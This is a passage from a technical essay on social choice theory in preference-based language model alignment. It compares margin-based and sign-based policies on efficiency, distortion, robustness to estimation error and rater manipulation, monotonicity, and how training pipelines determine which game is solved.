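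In Cai and Zheng's game, a player has to beat all the others at once, and this requirement matters. They compare the game with another multiplayer proposal, in which a player's payoff is the average of its win rates against the individual opponents. The margin policy is still an equilibrium of that game, so adding players in this way does not produce more varied responses.

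## Efficiency and welfare

A policy is efficient if no other policy would make some rater better off without making another worse off. To apply this to randomised policies, we must define when a rater who has only ranked the responses prefers one policy to another. Social choice theorists mostly use two definitions, each of which gives a different standard of efficiency. The margin policy meets both standards, but the sign policy can fail the weaker one.

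### Two ways for a rater to compare policies

Under stochastic dominance, a rater prefers policy p to policy q if, for every response x, p is at least as likely as q to produce something the rater likes at least as much as x, and is more likely to do so for some x. This happens exactly when p gives at least as much expected utility as q under every utility function that fits the rater's ranking. Many pairs of policies cannot be ranked this way. Brandl and colleagues give the example of a rater who ranks a, b, c and is comparing an even chance of a or c with a 2/3 chance of b and a 1/3 chance of c. The first policy is more likely to produce a, but the second is more likely to avoid c.

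Pairwise comparison, the definition from the Arrow-style theorem for margins, always gives an answer because it depends only on which policy is more likely to produce the better response. In the example, the first policy wins with probability 1/2 and loses with probability 1/3, so the rater prefers it. Brandt and colleagues interpret this as choosing the policy the rater is less likely to regret.

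Whenever stochastic dominance ranks two policies, pairwise comparison ranks them the same way. Pairwise comparison also ranks many pairs that stochastic dominance does not, so raters can agree on an improvement in more cases. Efficiency under pairwise comparison is therefore the stronger requirement.

Brandl and colleagues prove that margin policies always meet this stronger requirement, and that no other member of Fishburn's family meets even the weaker one for all numbers of raters and responses. To prove the first claim, suppose every rater is at least as likely to prefer q's response to p's as the reverse, and at least one is strictly more likely to. Averaging over raters then gives q a positive margin over p, so p is not a margin policy.

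Efficiency under pairwise comparison is odd in one respect, because these preferences can form cycles. Brandt and colleagues give an example with eight voters and five alternatives in which every sequence of unanimous improvements from a certain policy eventually leads back to it. Stochastic dominance has no such cycles, so violating efficiency under stochastic dominance, the weaker requirement, is the more serious objection to a policy.

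### Nine responses and five raters

Brandl and colleagues found the following example with the help of a computer:

| Rater | Ranking from best to worst |
|---|---|
| 1 | a, **d, i**, b, **e, g**, c, **f, h** |
| 2 | b, **f, i**, c, **d, g**, a, **e, h** |
| 3 | **e, h**, c, **d, g**, b, **f, i**, a |
| 4 | **e, g**, c, **f, h**, a, **d, i**, b |
| 5 | **f, h**, a, **d, i**, b, **e, g**, c |

The majority votes are symmetric. If the responses are arranged in a circle in the order a, i, e, c, h, d, b, g, f, each one beats those 1, 2, 5 and 6 places ahead of it and loses to the other four. Rotating the circle leaves the majority signs unchanged, so a rule that depends only on those signs and treats all responses alike must play each response with probability 1/9. The sign policy is one such rule.

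A new policy moves all the probability of g, h and i to d, e and f, so that d, e and f each have probability 2/9. In every ranking, the bold pairs match each of g, h and i with one of d, e and f directly above it. Every rater therefore sees three shifts of 1/9, each one place up the ranking, and prefers the new policy by stochastic dominance. The expected position of the response improves by only a third of a place.

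The majority sizes contain the information that the signs leave out. When one of d, e and f beats one of g, h and i, it wins 4 to 1, but when it loses, it loses only 3 to 2. The margin policy plays d, e and f with probability 1/3 each. Against a, b or c, one of these three wins by 3 raters and the other two lose by 1. Against g, h or i, two of them win by 3 and the other loses by 1. By pairwise comparison, raters 3, 4 and 5 prefer the margin policy to the uniform one, and raters 1 and 2 are indifferent.

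Brandl and colleagues extend the example to any larger number of responses and to 7 raters or 9 or more. They see it as an argument against all rules that use only the majority relation, though it applies only to rules that treat responses alike. A rule that always picks a single response passes the test as long as no other response is unanimously preferred to that response.

The sign policy also never plays a response that every rater ranks below some other response, at least when no votes are tied. The better response would cover the worse one, and the sign policy plays only uncovered responses. The waste in the nine-response example comes from mixing responses that are each defensible on their own.

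### Why the simulations found no failure

Brandl and colleagues found no case in their simulations where the sign policy was inefficient under stochastic dominance. They conclude that such failures are extremely rare and may never occur in practice.

This is partly because the two policies usually have the same support. Suppose some shift of probability improves the sign policy for everyone. If the margin policy also uses all the responses that lose probability, a small enough version of the same shift would improve it too. But the margin policy is efficient, so this is impossible. The sign policy can therefore be inefficient only when it uses a response outside the essential set. In the nine-response example, it uses six such responses.

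The simulations were also an easy test. If every response is some rater's favourite, every policy is efficient under stochastic dominance, because any change of policy makes at least one response less likely, and the rater who likes that response best could be worse off. With 501 simulated voters and at most 21 alternatives, every alternative would have been some voter's favourite in nearly every run, so almost no rule could have failed. The runs with 5 voters and 21 alternatives are better evidence, since most of the alternatives were nobody's favourite.

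A developer with many raters of varied tastes will rarely find a change that they all welcome. Efficiency therefore rules out very few policies, and choosing among the rest means weighing some raters' gains against others' losses.

### Distance as a measure of cost

Distortion is a way to do this weighing. It assumes that the votes reflect numerical costs or utilities, and it measures how far a rule that uses only the votes can fall short of the best total. In the metric version, raters and responses are points in a space, and a rater's cost is the distance to the response the model gives. The social cost of a response is the sum of all raters' distances to it. A rule's metric distortion is the highest possible ratio of its expected social cost to that of the best response, over all rankings and all distances consistent with them. A rule that always chose the best response would have a distortion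 of 1.

Suppose x and y are one unit apart, 49 of 100 raters are at x, and the other 51 are just on y's side of the midpoint. Response y wins the vote, so both policies always play it. Its social cost is about 74.5, against 25.5 for x. The ratio is about 2.9, and it approaches 3 as the majority shrinks towards half, so neither policy can have a distortion below 3.

Frank and Lederer credit Moses Charikar and co-authors with showing in 2024 that the margin policy's distortion is exactly 3. Frank and Lederer prove that the sign policy's is 4. If x beats y, the social cost of x is at most 3 times that of y. If x only beats something that beats y, the factor is at most 5. Every response that the sign policy plays either beats any other given response or beats something that beats it. The policy also breaks even against the best response, so it loses to that response at most half the time. In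 the worst case, the factor is 3 half the time and 5 the other half, which averages 4.

Each result is the best possible for rules with the same information and any number of responses, as *Metric Distortion for Tournament Voting and Beyond* (2025) also notes. Lin and Wang (2026), in *Improved Metric Distortion Bounds for Deterministic Weighted-Tournament Voting Rules*, review the current bounds for most kinds of rule:

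| What the rule sees | Lowest distortion with randomising | Lowest distortion without |
|---|---|---|
| Majority signs | 4 | 5 |
| Majority margins | 3 | between 3.18 and 3.83 |
| Full rankings | between 2.113 and 2.125 | 3 |

With three responses and no ties, both policies have a distortion of 3. The sign policy matches the margin policy here because a uniform policy over a three-way cycle is on average one step from any response. In Hoang's five-response example, the sign policy's average distance rises to 4/3 steps and its worst-case distortion to about 3.67.

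For a single draw, however, every response that the sign policy plays has a distortion of at most 5. *Distortion of Metric Voting with Bounded Randomness* (2026) proves a bound of 4 + √17, or about 8.12, for the margin policy. The true figure could be lower, but the two-step argument does not establish a bound of 5 here because the margin policy can play covered responses.

Metric distortion is also a questionable way to rank rules. Choosing a random rater's favourite has a distortion of 3, the same as the margin policy, although it can pass over a compromise that nearly everyone ranks second. *Metric Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Goyal and Sarmasarkar, 2024) finds that distortion results fit the usual opinions of voting rules better when voters make random errors. According to *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion*, an equal mixture of the margin policy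 and a rule similar to choosing a random rater's favourite achieves a distortion of 2.5. A developer who cared only about this measure would therefore use neither of the two policies on its own.

Frank and Lederer also measured typical performance by generating 1,000 elections for each combination of 14 models of voters' preferences, three numbers of alternatives up to 15, and electorates of 11 to 201. They computed each election's worst distortion over all distances that fit the rankings. The averages usually fell between 2 and 2.5, and the margin and sign policies were almost indistinguishable. The same was true of elections built from 2017 Spotify charts, which treated each country's daily ranking as a vote and typically had 40 to 50 countries and about 20 songs.

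These averages include the elections with a Condorcet winner, where the two policies are identical, so they do not show how the policies compare within cycles. A developer who picks the sign policy for other reasons would still probably lose little on average by this measure.

### Utilities and noisy comparisons

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) applies distortion to language model training. Each rater has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response, and utilities can differ between raters in any way. A rater with utilities u(y) and u(y') prefers y to y' with probability σ(β(u(y) − u(y'))), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). This is the Bradley–Terry model applied to each rater separately, and a higher β means less noise. Distortion here is the best average utility divided by the average utility that the trained policy achieves.

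For Nash learning from human feedback, which plays the margin game, they prove a distortion of exactly

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

If raters choose the worst possible response over the best in 1 per cent of comparisons between the two, β is about 4.6 and the distortion is about 2.34, so in the worst case the policy achieves about 43 per cent of the best average utility.

The proof depends on the shape of σ. Preference probability rises fastest when two utilities are nearly equal, at a rate of β/4 per unit of utility. Over the whole range from 0 to 1 it rises by only σ(β) − 1/2. It follows that, for every rater,

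P(y over y') − 1/2 ≤ (β/4) · u(y) − (σ(β) − 1/2) · u(y').

If y is drawn from the margin policy and y' from the policy with the highest average utility, the left side, averaged over these draws and over raters, is at least zero because no policy beats the margin policy. The highest average utility is therefore at most (β/4) / (σ(β) − 1/2) times the margin policy's average utility, and this ratio equals the formula above.

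No method can guarantee more if each rater makes only one comparison. Suppose a small minority has utility 1 for response a and 0 for everything else, while the majority has a tiny utility for everything except a. With the right group sizes, every comparison splits 50–50, so a cannot be identified from the data, even though its average utility is much higher. Margins have no advantage over signs here, because both are zero.

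The guarantee still holds when the policy must stay close to a reference policy, provided the comparison is with the best policy that is equally close. Standard training with a reward model does worse. Its distortion is at least about β for large β, and it can grow exponentially in β under the same constraint.

*Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Alipour and Goyal, 2026) covers rules that use only majority signs, which Gölz and colleagues do not analyse. One is the Copeland rule, which picks the response that wins the most majority votes and has at most twice the distortion of the margin policy. Alipour and Goyal also show that every deterministic rule that uses only signs, or margins rounded to a fixed precision, has a distortion of at least nearly 5β/8 for large β, compared with about β/2 for the margin policy.

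Neither paper covers the sign policy, but the lemmas in the second imply a bound on its distortion. If D is the margin policy's distortion, a response that beats the best response has at least 1/D of the best response's average utility. A response that loses to the best response, but beats some other response that beats it, has at least 1/(2D). The sign policy plays only the best response and responses of these two kinds, and it loses to the best response at most half the time. Its average utility is therefore at least 3/(4D) of the best response's, so its distortion is at most 4D/3. The metric model has the same ratio of 4 to 3. With β at 4.6, the bound is about 3.13, against 2.34 for the margin policy, though the sign policy's true distortion may be lower.

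### What the welfare results assume

All these results add up utilities or costs across raters, so one rater's intense dislike and another's mild preference must be measured on a common scale. Neither game uses any information about intensity. In the two-response example with 51 raters near the midpoint, both policies choose the response with nearly three times the social cost of the other. A utilitarian developer would probably gain more by asking raters how strongly they feel than by switching between margins and signs.

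Ratios of utilities are also meaningful only if the zero point is. If every rater's utility is 0.1 for one response and 0.01 for another, the first is ten times as good by this measure. But with β at 4.6, raters prefer it only about 60 per cent of the time, because their choices depend on the difference between the utilities. Alipour and Goyal call the ratio an unstable way to evaluate rules.

The metric model avoids that problem but restricts what people can like. Gölz and colleagues point out that, in this model, if one person likes both x and y and another likes x, the second must like y too. This is hard to believe when x and y are jokes or poems.

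Good average results can also mask losses to particular groups. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, note that the guarantee for Nash learning covers the whole population but not the groups within it. They tested this with people's ratings of four coffees. In the group that fared worst, Nash learning had an average distortion of 1.28, compared with 1.08 for a method that could treat groups differently.

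Someone who thinks that a majority vote settles a question can reject the benchmark. In the example where every comparison splits evenly, the "best" response is one that a small minority loves and that gives everyone else nothing. Failing to find it matters only if the minority's strong feelings should outweigh the majority's weak ones, and supporters of majority rule often deny this. The nine-response example is harder for them to dismiss, because all five raters prefer the change and so no rater's gain has to be weighed against another's loss.

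## Errors, shifts in opinion and strategic raters

A developer estimates the preference probabilities from a sample of raters, who may be too few, may not resemble the model's users, or may not answer honestly. Small errors in these estimates can lower the margin policy's win rate only slightly, though they can change the policy completely. The sign policy doesn't change unless an error changes a majority, but a single wrong majority can make it perform much worse when judged by the true majority signs.

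### The cost of an estimation error

Suppose every estimated preference probability is within e of the true one. According to the estimates, the margin policy wins at least half the time against any rival. Its true win rate is an average of true preference probabilities, each at most e below its estimate, so the policy wins at least 1/2 − e of the time.

This assumes that the estimates for y over y' and for y' over y sum to 1. A learned preference model may not satisfy this condition. The best policy might then score only 1/2 − e even under the estimates, which weakens the guarantee under the true preferences to 1/2 − 2e.

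The sign policy has no such bound. Suppose there are two responses, and 51 per cent of raters prefer x to y, but only 49 per cent do in the sample. Both policies then always play y. A random rater prefers y to x 49 per cent of the time, so the margin policy falls short of its target by one percentage point. In the sign game, y loses to x every time, which is the worst possible result.

The damage is smaller when the sign policy mixes. If the sample shows that a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, but a really beats c, the uniform policy loses the majority vote to a two times out of three and ties the rest of the time. In general, the loss depends on how often the policy plays the misjudged responses, not on how close the misjudged votes were.

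A supporter of signs could reasonably reply that losing a vote by 49 to 51 does little harm, but this reply relies on the size of the majority, which the sign game leaves out.

Close votes also take many comparisons to settle. By Hoeffding's inequality, the share observed in n independent comparisons misses the true share by t or more with probability at most 2exp(−2nt²). Settling a 51 per cent majority with 95 per cent confidence requires a t of 0.01, which takes about 18,000 comparisons. A 97 per cent majority takes nine. The bound is conservative, but even the usual normal approximation gives about 9,600 for the first case, far more than most datasets have for one pair of responses. A panel of 17 raters, about the average in OpenAI's CoVal dataset, would pick the wrong side of a 51–49 split about 47 per cent of the time.

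A developer who uses margins can stop collecting comparisons sooner than one who uses signs. Estimates within five percentage points guarantee a win rate of at least 45 per cent and take about 740 comparisons per pair. To cover all 171 pairs among 19 responses at once, the developer would need about 1,800 comparisons per pair, whereas settling every 51 per cent majority would take about 44,000. A guarantee of 49 per cent would take as many comparisons with margins as with signs.

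### Both policies can jump near a tie

A small change in the data can make both policies jump, and the margin policy can jump further than the sign policy. In the 100-rater example, c leads a by 52 to 48, and the margin policy plays c 94 per cent of the time and a 2 per cent. If three raters change their minds about these two, a leads by 51 to 49. Since a also beats b, it is now a Condorcet winner, and both policies always play it. This change moves 98 per cent of the margin policy's probability and two thirds of the sign policy's.

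The rule for three-response cycles gives the size of the jump. Suppose a beats b by u, b beats c by v, and c's lead over a shrinks to zero and then reverses. Just before the reversal, the margin policy plays c with probability close to u/(u + v) and a with nearly all the rest. Just after it, the policy always plays a. The jump is larger than the sign policy's whenever u is more than twice v.

The margin policy's performance changes smoothly. If the developer keeps the old margin policy after the three raters change their minds, it still wins 47 per cent of the time against a. The old sign policy would lose two votes out of three to a.

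The jump is consistent with the continuity condition that ruled out the sign policy. When a and c tie exactly, every mixture of the two that plays a at least 1/48 of the time is optimal in the margin game. As the margin between a and c goes to zero from either side, the policy approaches one of these optimal mixtures.

### Shifts that flip no majority

Opinion can also move without reversing any vote, and then only the margin policy can change. Khalaf and colleagues illustrate this with three language models and two groups of users. Among people who write in English, model 1 beats models 2 and 3, and model 2 beats model 3. Among people who write in Spanish, model 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3, and 3 beats 1. Every majority in both groups is 80 to 20. The rule for three-response cycles gives the policies for the combined population:

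| Share of English users | Margin policy for models 1, 2 and 3 | Sign policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 33.3%, 33.3%, 33.3% | 1/3 each |
| 20% | 38.5%, 23.1%, 38.5% | 1/3 each |
| 40% | 45.5%, 9.1%, 45.5% | 1/3 each |
| 49% | 49.5%, 1.0%, 49.5% | 1/3 each |
| 51% | 100%, 0%, 0% | model 1 only |

As the English share grows from 0 to 49 per cent, the margin policy gradually drops model 2. Then both policies jump together.

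The sign policy does not respond to the gradual part, which is correct if that part is an accident of sampling but not if the product's users really have changed. Neither policy distinguishes between the two cases.

### Robust lotteries

Khalaf and colleagues propose a robust lottery to remedy this sensitivity. Like the margin policy, it maximises its worst result over all opponents, but the worst case also covers a set of plausible margins. In the main version, the developer divides the raters into groups, lets up to a fraction ρ of the total weight move between groups, and finds the lottery with a linear program. When ρ = 0, this is the ordinary margin policy, and when ρ = 1, any group could make up the entire population, so the lottery maximises its worst result over all groups and opponents.

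In the two-language example with ρ = 1, the robust lottery picks model 1 two thirds of the time and model 2 one third. It wins at least 40 per cent of comparisons in each group against any opponent. Model 1 alone would win only 20 per cent against model 3 among Spanish users.

The experiments use votes from leaderboards where people compare language models. Khalaf and colleagues grouped the LMArena votes by the language of the prompt and the HUMAINE votes by the rater's ethnic group. They computed the lotteries from 80 per cent of the votes and tested them on the rest.

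Groups often disagreed about which model was better. For the five most disputed pairs on LMArena, two randomly drawn groups favoured different models 42 to 47 per cent of the time. Opus 4 Thinking, for instance, was stronger overall than Gemini 2.0 Flash, but Gemini 2.0 Flash did much better against it in languages other than English.

On the pooled LMArena votes, the margin policy always chose Gemini 2.5 Pro. Khalaf and colleagues report that the robust lottery gave 36.3 per cent of the probability to Gemini, 29.7 per cent to DeepSeek R1, 27.4 per cent to an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick and 6.7 per cent to Opus 4. Raising ρ improved the win rate in the worst group and lowered it modestly in the best. It also narrowed the gap between win rates on the fitting votes and on the held-out votes from about 6 per cent to about 2.

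The weakness these results show comes from pooling the groups, which both policies do, so the results are not evidence for using signs instead of margins. If the margin policy always plays one model, that model beats or ties every other in the pooled votes, and without ties the sign policy always plays it too.

Khalaf and colleagues also prove a bound on sampling error. With K groups and n sampled votes, they set ρ to √(K/n) + √(2 ln(2/δ)/n). With probability at least 1 − δ, the robust lottery's average margin against any rival is then at least −4ρ. The bound assumes that each group's margins are known and only the group sizes are uncertain. It is not a reason to prefer the robust lottery, because the ordinary margin policy has a tighter bound. Moving a fraction ρ of the weight between groups changes each pooled margin by at most 2ρ, so by the argument for estimation errors, the ordinary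 policy's average margin is at least −2ρ. The robust lottery's smaller gap on held-out votes is a better reason to prefer it.

Robustness also has drawbacks. With three or more options, robust lotteries violate population-consistency, the main condition that singled out the margin policy. With ρ = 1, the sizes of the groups also stop mattering. If English users made up 99 per cent of the population in the two-language example, the lottery would still play model 2 a third of the time and would win only 40 per cent against model 1.

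### More support can mean a smaller share

Monotonicity requires that a response never lose probability because raters come to like it better, and the margin policy violates it. In the five-rater example, P(a over b) is 0.6, P(b over c) is 0.8 and P(c over a) is 0.6, and the policy plays a with probability 0.60. If P(a over b) rises to 0.8 and nothing else changes, the margins become 0.6, 0.6 and 0.2, and a's probability falls to 3/7, about 0.43.

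In a three-response cycle, a response always loses probability when it does better against the response it already beats, and gains probability when it does better against the one that beats it. The policy plays a partly to counter b, so when a beats b by a larger margin, a lower probability of a is enough.

The new probabilities of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.6 could not come from raters with consistent rankings. A ranking can agree with at most two of "a over b", "b over c" and "c over a", so the three probabilities can sum to at most 2, and these sum to 2.2. They could come from raters who contradict themselves or from a learned preference model. But consistent raters can produce the same effect. In the 100-rater example, a's share fell from 25 to 2 per cent after 46 raters moved it up their rankings.

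With three responses and no ties, the sign policy never violates monotonicity, because a's probability can only go from 0 to 1/3 or to 1 as it wins more votes. With more responses it can. In the following example, the only change is that a reverses its defeat by b:

| Response | Beats, after the change | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | b, c, d | 1/3 | 7/25 |
| b | d, e, f, g | 1/3 | 1/25 |
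| c | b, e, f, g | 1/3 | 5/25 |
| d | c, f, g | 0 | 3/25 |
| e | a, d, f | 0 | 3/25 |
| f | a, g | 0 | 1/25 |
| g | a, e | 0 | 5/25 |

Before the change, b beats a, a beats c and c beats b, and each of the other four loses to two of these three. Afterwards, every response breaks even against the new mixture. For instance, a beats b, c and d, whose weights total 9, and loses to e, f and g, whose weights also total 9. Winning one more vote lowers a's share of the mixture from 33 to 28 per cent.

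A weaker property holds in both games. If a does better against b and nothing else changes, a's probability relative to b's cannot fall. To see this, let p be optimal before the change and q after it, and let d be the increase in a's payoff against b.

1. Before the change, q cannot beat p, so q's average payoff against p is at most zero.
2. After the change, q is optimal, so its average payoff against p is at least zero.
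3. The change adds d·(q(a)p(b) − q(b)p(a)) to that payoff, because only meetings between a and b are affected.
4. This amount therefore cannot be negative, so if d is positive, q(a)p(b) is at least q(b)p(a).

In the five-rater example, a is three times as likely as b both before and after the change. In the seven-response example, the ratio rises from 1 to 7. If the change is too small to alter any majority, the sign game and its solution stay the same.

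### Monotonicity in Nash learning

Holliday and colleagues show that the penalty for departing from the reference policy can restore monotonicity in Nash learning from human feedback. Let τ be the weight of this penalty when the payoffs are preference probabilities. If raters can have any preferences, including inconsistent ones, Nash learning satisfies monotonicity exactly when τ is at least 3/8. If each rater has a consistent ranking, with or without ties, the threshold is 1/8.

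The two thresholds come from a feedback effect. Under the penalty, a response's probability is proportional to its reference probability times exp(m/(2τ)), where m is its average margin against the trained policy. When a rater moves a response x up, its improved margins help it directly, but the probabilities of the other responses also shift, which can hurt x. For any x, y and z, the size of this effect depends on the margins of x over y, y over z and z over x. Their sum can reach 3 in general, but only 1 when every rater has a consistent ranking. Because the margins are divided by 2τ, the feedback weakens as the penalty grows. The remaining factor of 4 in the thresholds arises because p(1 − p) is at most 1/4 for any probability p.

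Below the threshold, monotonicity fails only for some combinations of preferences and reference policy. Training normally uses a τ well below the threshold. In the original experiments, Munos and colleagues tried values of τ from 0.005 to 0.02 and reported results for 0.008, about a sixteenth of the lower threshold.

To see how often this matters, Holliday and colleagues combined the rankings in CoVal with reference policies from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Mistral Nemo families of base models. With τ at 0.01, about 5 per cent of the sensitive profiles, those where one rater could change some probability by at least 0.01, contained a monotonicity violation of at least that size. None did with τ at 0.1. In one case, a single rater ranked a response higher and its probability fell from 0.59 to 0.45. The base model had strongly favoured another response, but violations also occurred with a uniform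 reference policy, including a fall from 0.73 to 0.53.

Under Nash learning, adding a rater who ranks a response first can lower that response's probability, and adding one who ranks it last can raise it. Both failures can occur at every value of τ. In one CoVal profile with a uniform reference policy, adding a rater who ranked a response first cut its probability from 0.23 to 0.04. Such failures occurred in up to about 18 per cent of the sensitive profiles tested.

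This is consistent with the earlier result that a rater never loses by voting under the margin policy. That result compares whole policies, and a rater can be better off overall even if their favourite becomes less likely.

Direct preference optimisation always satisfies monotonicity, but it fails the tests for new raters about as often as Nash learning, or more often. At its default setting, it fails them in 14 to 20 per cent of sensitive profiles.

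The order of training had the largest effects. Holliday and colleagues split the raters into two groups and applied Nash learning to each in turn, using the first result as the reference policy for the second. With τ at 0.01, reversing the order changed the final result by at least 0.01 for some split in 18 to 21 per cent of all profiles. The median difference among those profiles was at least 0.35 in total variation distance, so reversing the order typically moved more than a third of the probability. When they trained real models, violations of monotonicity were again infrequent and mostly small, but the order of training often had a large effect.

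Holliday and colleagues do not think these failures are a reason to reject Nash learning, but they use them to argue against the axiomatic case for margins, since its axioms are "not clearly more compelling than monotonicity". That seems right, although it doesn't help the sign policy, which also violates monotonicity. They did not test the sign game, so it is unknown how often it would violate monotonicity on the same data.

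### Raters who misreport

The bound on estimation errors also limits what dishonest raters can do. If a share s of the raters lie in any way, each preference probability is off by at most s. Judged by the raters' true preferences, the margin policy then still wins with probability at least 1/2 − s against any rival, although raters can benefit from lying.

In an example from Brandl and colleagues, three raters rank four responses a, d, c, b; c, b, a, d; and b, d, a, c. Here a beats c, c beats b and b beats a, while d loses to both a and b. Every majority is two to one, so both policies play a, b and c with probability 1/3 each. Now the third rater pretends to prefer c to a. This makes c beat a, and both policies now play b, c and d with probability 1/3 each. The lie has replaced a with d, which the third rater prefers, and left the probabilities of b and c unchanged. The rater therefore gains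 under any utility function that fits their true ranking. The example works for every game in Fishburn's family, since all the margins are 1.

Protection against lying is much better when a Condorcet winner exists. Brandl and colleagues prove that no single rater can then gain by lying in any game of the family, if raters compare policies by which is likelier to give the response they prefer. The proof for the margin game is short. Let x be the Condorcet winner. The rater already votes against x wherever they prefer the other response, so a lie can only help responses they rank below x in their matchups with x. One rater's lie changes a margin by at most 2, and x leads every response by at least 1. After the lie, a response the rater ranks below x can beat x by at most 1, while a response they prefer to x still loses by at least 1. The new margin policy must at least break even against x,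 so it plays responses the rater ranks below x at least as often as ones they prefer to x, and the rater has not gained.

Hoang proves that the sign policy keeps this protection when any number of raters with the same ranking lie together. A majority that they reverse still counts only as 1, however many they are. Under margins, a larger group can make a bad response beat x by a large margin, and a small probability of that response is then enough to offset a large probability of a response they like.

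An example from Hoang with 15 raters shows the difference. Seven raters rank x, y, z, three rank y, x, z, three rank y, z, x, and two rank z, y, x. The Condorcet winner is y, so both policies choose it with certainty. If the seven report x, z, y instead, z beats y by 3, x beats z by 5 and y beats x by 1. The margin policy then plays x with probability 3/9, y with 5/9 and z with 1/9, so the seven get a response they prefer to y three times as often as one they like less. The sign policy becomes uniform, so they get better and worse responses equally often and gain nothing. Hoang uses this example against the Schulze method, a deterministic rule that drops the narrowest majorities until some option is unbeaten. With the misreported rankings, it would elect x.

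Hoang also shows that this protection is nearly unique to the sign policy. No other rule that uses only majority signs has it. Any rule that uses margins and has it must agree with the sign policy whenever there are no ties and the majority margins over all pairs sum to less than 1.

If raters with different rankings can conspire, no rule that always elects Condorcet winners is safe. Hoang's proof needs only four options and seven raters, two of whom lie. However, the sign policy is safe from every group when the options can be placed on a line, such as from left to right in politics, and every rater prefers the closer of any two options on the same side of their favourite. This holds even if the liars report rankings that do not fit the line. The margin policy is not safe even then, since the preferences of the 15 raters fit a line with y in the middle.

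All of this depends on how raters compare policies. Suppose the seven raters care a lot about getting x and hardly mind whether they get y or z. If they compare policies by expected utility, they would welcome the uniform policy, so lying would benefit them under signs as well. *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions* (2025) proves a more general result for voters who all assign the same utilities to their first choice, second choice and so on. Whatever those utilities are, with at least four options and five voters (except electorates of six or eight), voters can sometimes gain by lying under any rule that always elects Condorcet winners. Brandt and colleagues prove a similar impossibility for pairwise comparison with four or more options, and construct a rule that avoids it with three.

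### Lies without a Condorcet winner

When there is no Condorcet winner, the margin policy is easier to manipulate. Brandl and colleagues prove that some rater can always gain by lying if every response is beaten by another and each possible ranking is held by at least one rater. The proof extends to any payoff that strictly increases with the margin, so it doesn't cover the sign game, where the payoff depends only on which response wins the majority.

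In a three-response cycle, a rater can benefit from a lie that understates their favourite's lead. Suppose a beats b by at least 3 raters, b beats c and c beats a. If a rater who ranks them a, b, c claims to prefer b to a, the lead of a over b falls by 2. The probability of c is proportional to that lead, so c becomes less likely, and both a and b become more likely.

The 48 raters who rank a, b, c in the 100-rater example have good reason to report b above a, because the margin policy chooses c, their last choice, 94 per cent of the time. One of them acting alone lowers c's probability by only about 0.1 percentage points. If 46 do it together, a's lead over b shrinks to 51–49 and c's probability falls to 25 per cent. The sign policy does not change in either case, because a still beats b.

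The theorem requires every possible ranking of the responses to appear in the panel. Five responses have 120 possible rankings and ten have more than 3.6 million, so no realistic panel meets this condition for a long list. The theorem is therefore weak evidence about language models, though manipulation can still occur when the condition fails.

Brandl and colleagues also simulated elections with three to six alternatives and up to 29 voters, with the same preference model as in their other experiments. For each setting they drew 2,000 profiles and tried every possible lie by a single voter. They counted a lie as successful only if it helped the voter under every utility function that fits the voter's ranking. As the number of voters grew, the share of profiles in which a voter could manipulate the margin policy quickly approached the share without a Condorcet winner, about 25 per cent for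 five alternatives. With five alternatives, the share of profiles in which a voter could manipulate the sign policy was significantly lower and fell as the electorate grew, because a single voter can rarely reverse a majority in a large group.

These frequencies cover only raters acting alone. A lone rater who sees two responses at a time and never learns the totals would struggle to find a lie that helps. An organised group is a more serious threat. The sign policy resists such a group until it is large enough to flip a majority, which may take only a few raters in a close vote.

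## Which game a training pipeline sets up

A developer can choose between margins and signs without noticing, because the payoffs depend on how the pipeline turns raters' judgments into labels. Two teams with the same raters and loss function can therefore train towards different policies. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a mathematical overview, describes the learned preference as the probability that the oracle behind the dataset prefers one answer to another. That oracle could be a random person, a committee or a piece of software, and each leads to different payoffs.

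### When single raters label the pairs

Nash learning from human feedback starts with a preference model, which reads a prompt and two responses and outputs the probability that the first response is better. Munos and colleagues use a cross-entropy loss to fit theirs to the choices of randomly drawn people. For each comparison, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. If a share p of raters prefers y to y' and the model outputs q, the average loss is −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q), which is lowest at q = p. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the output is therefore P(y over y'), so training on it sets up the margin game.

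At each training step, the policy produces one response to a prompt and an opponent policy produces another. The preference model's output for the pair is the reward for the first response. Munos and colleagues note that a developer with human raters available could skip the preference model and use a single rater's verdict, 1 or 0, as the reward. The update is linear in the payoff, so its average is the same as with P itself.

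Later work makes similar assumptions. *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (2025) treats each binary label as a random draw that equals 1 with probability P. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that much of the theory takes the payoffs as known, although in practice a learner discovers them only through costly comparisons. *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning* (Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues, 2026) evaluates AI agents instead of training them. It scores each outcome −1, 0 or +1 and averages the scores, which gives margins. But it also lets users choose any smooth, odd function to combine averages from different sets of agents. A steep enough function would bring the payoffs close to signs.

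This all depends on the preference model generalising from one pair to another. If each pair has one label, a model that memorised the labels would output 0 or 1 for every pair. Training would then solve a sign game built from individual labels, and for a pair that splits 51 to 49, the payoff would have the wrong sign 49 per cent of the time.

Accuracy, a common quality check, would not reveal whether the model's outputs are real vote shares. Munos and colleagues measured it as how often the model's output was on the same side of one half as the human label. On a test set of high-confidence comparisons, it peaked at about 78 per cent, against 76 per cent for a reward model of the same size. A model that output 0.51 wherever the true share was 0.97 would be as accurate as one that output 0.97. Accuracy therefore tests the payoffs of the sign game, although training uses those of the margin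 game.

### How payoffs end up at 0 or 1

Some datasets record only the majority's choice for each pair, so the best-fitting output is the probability that the majority prefers y. If the whole population votes, that probability is 0 or 1 (apart from ties), so the same loss function sets up the sign game.

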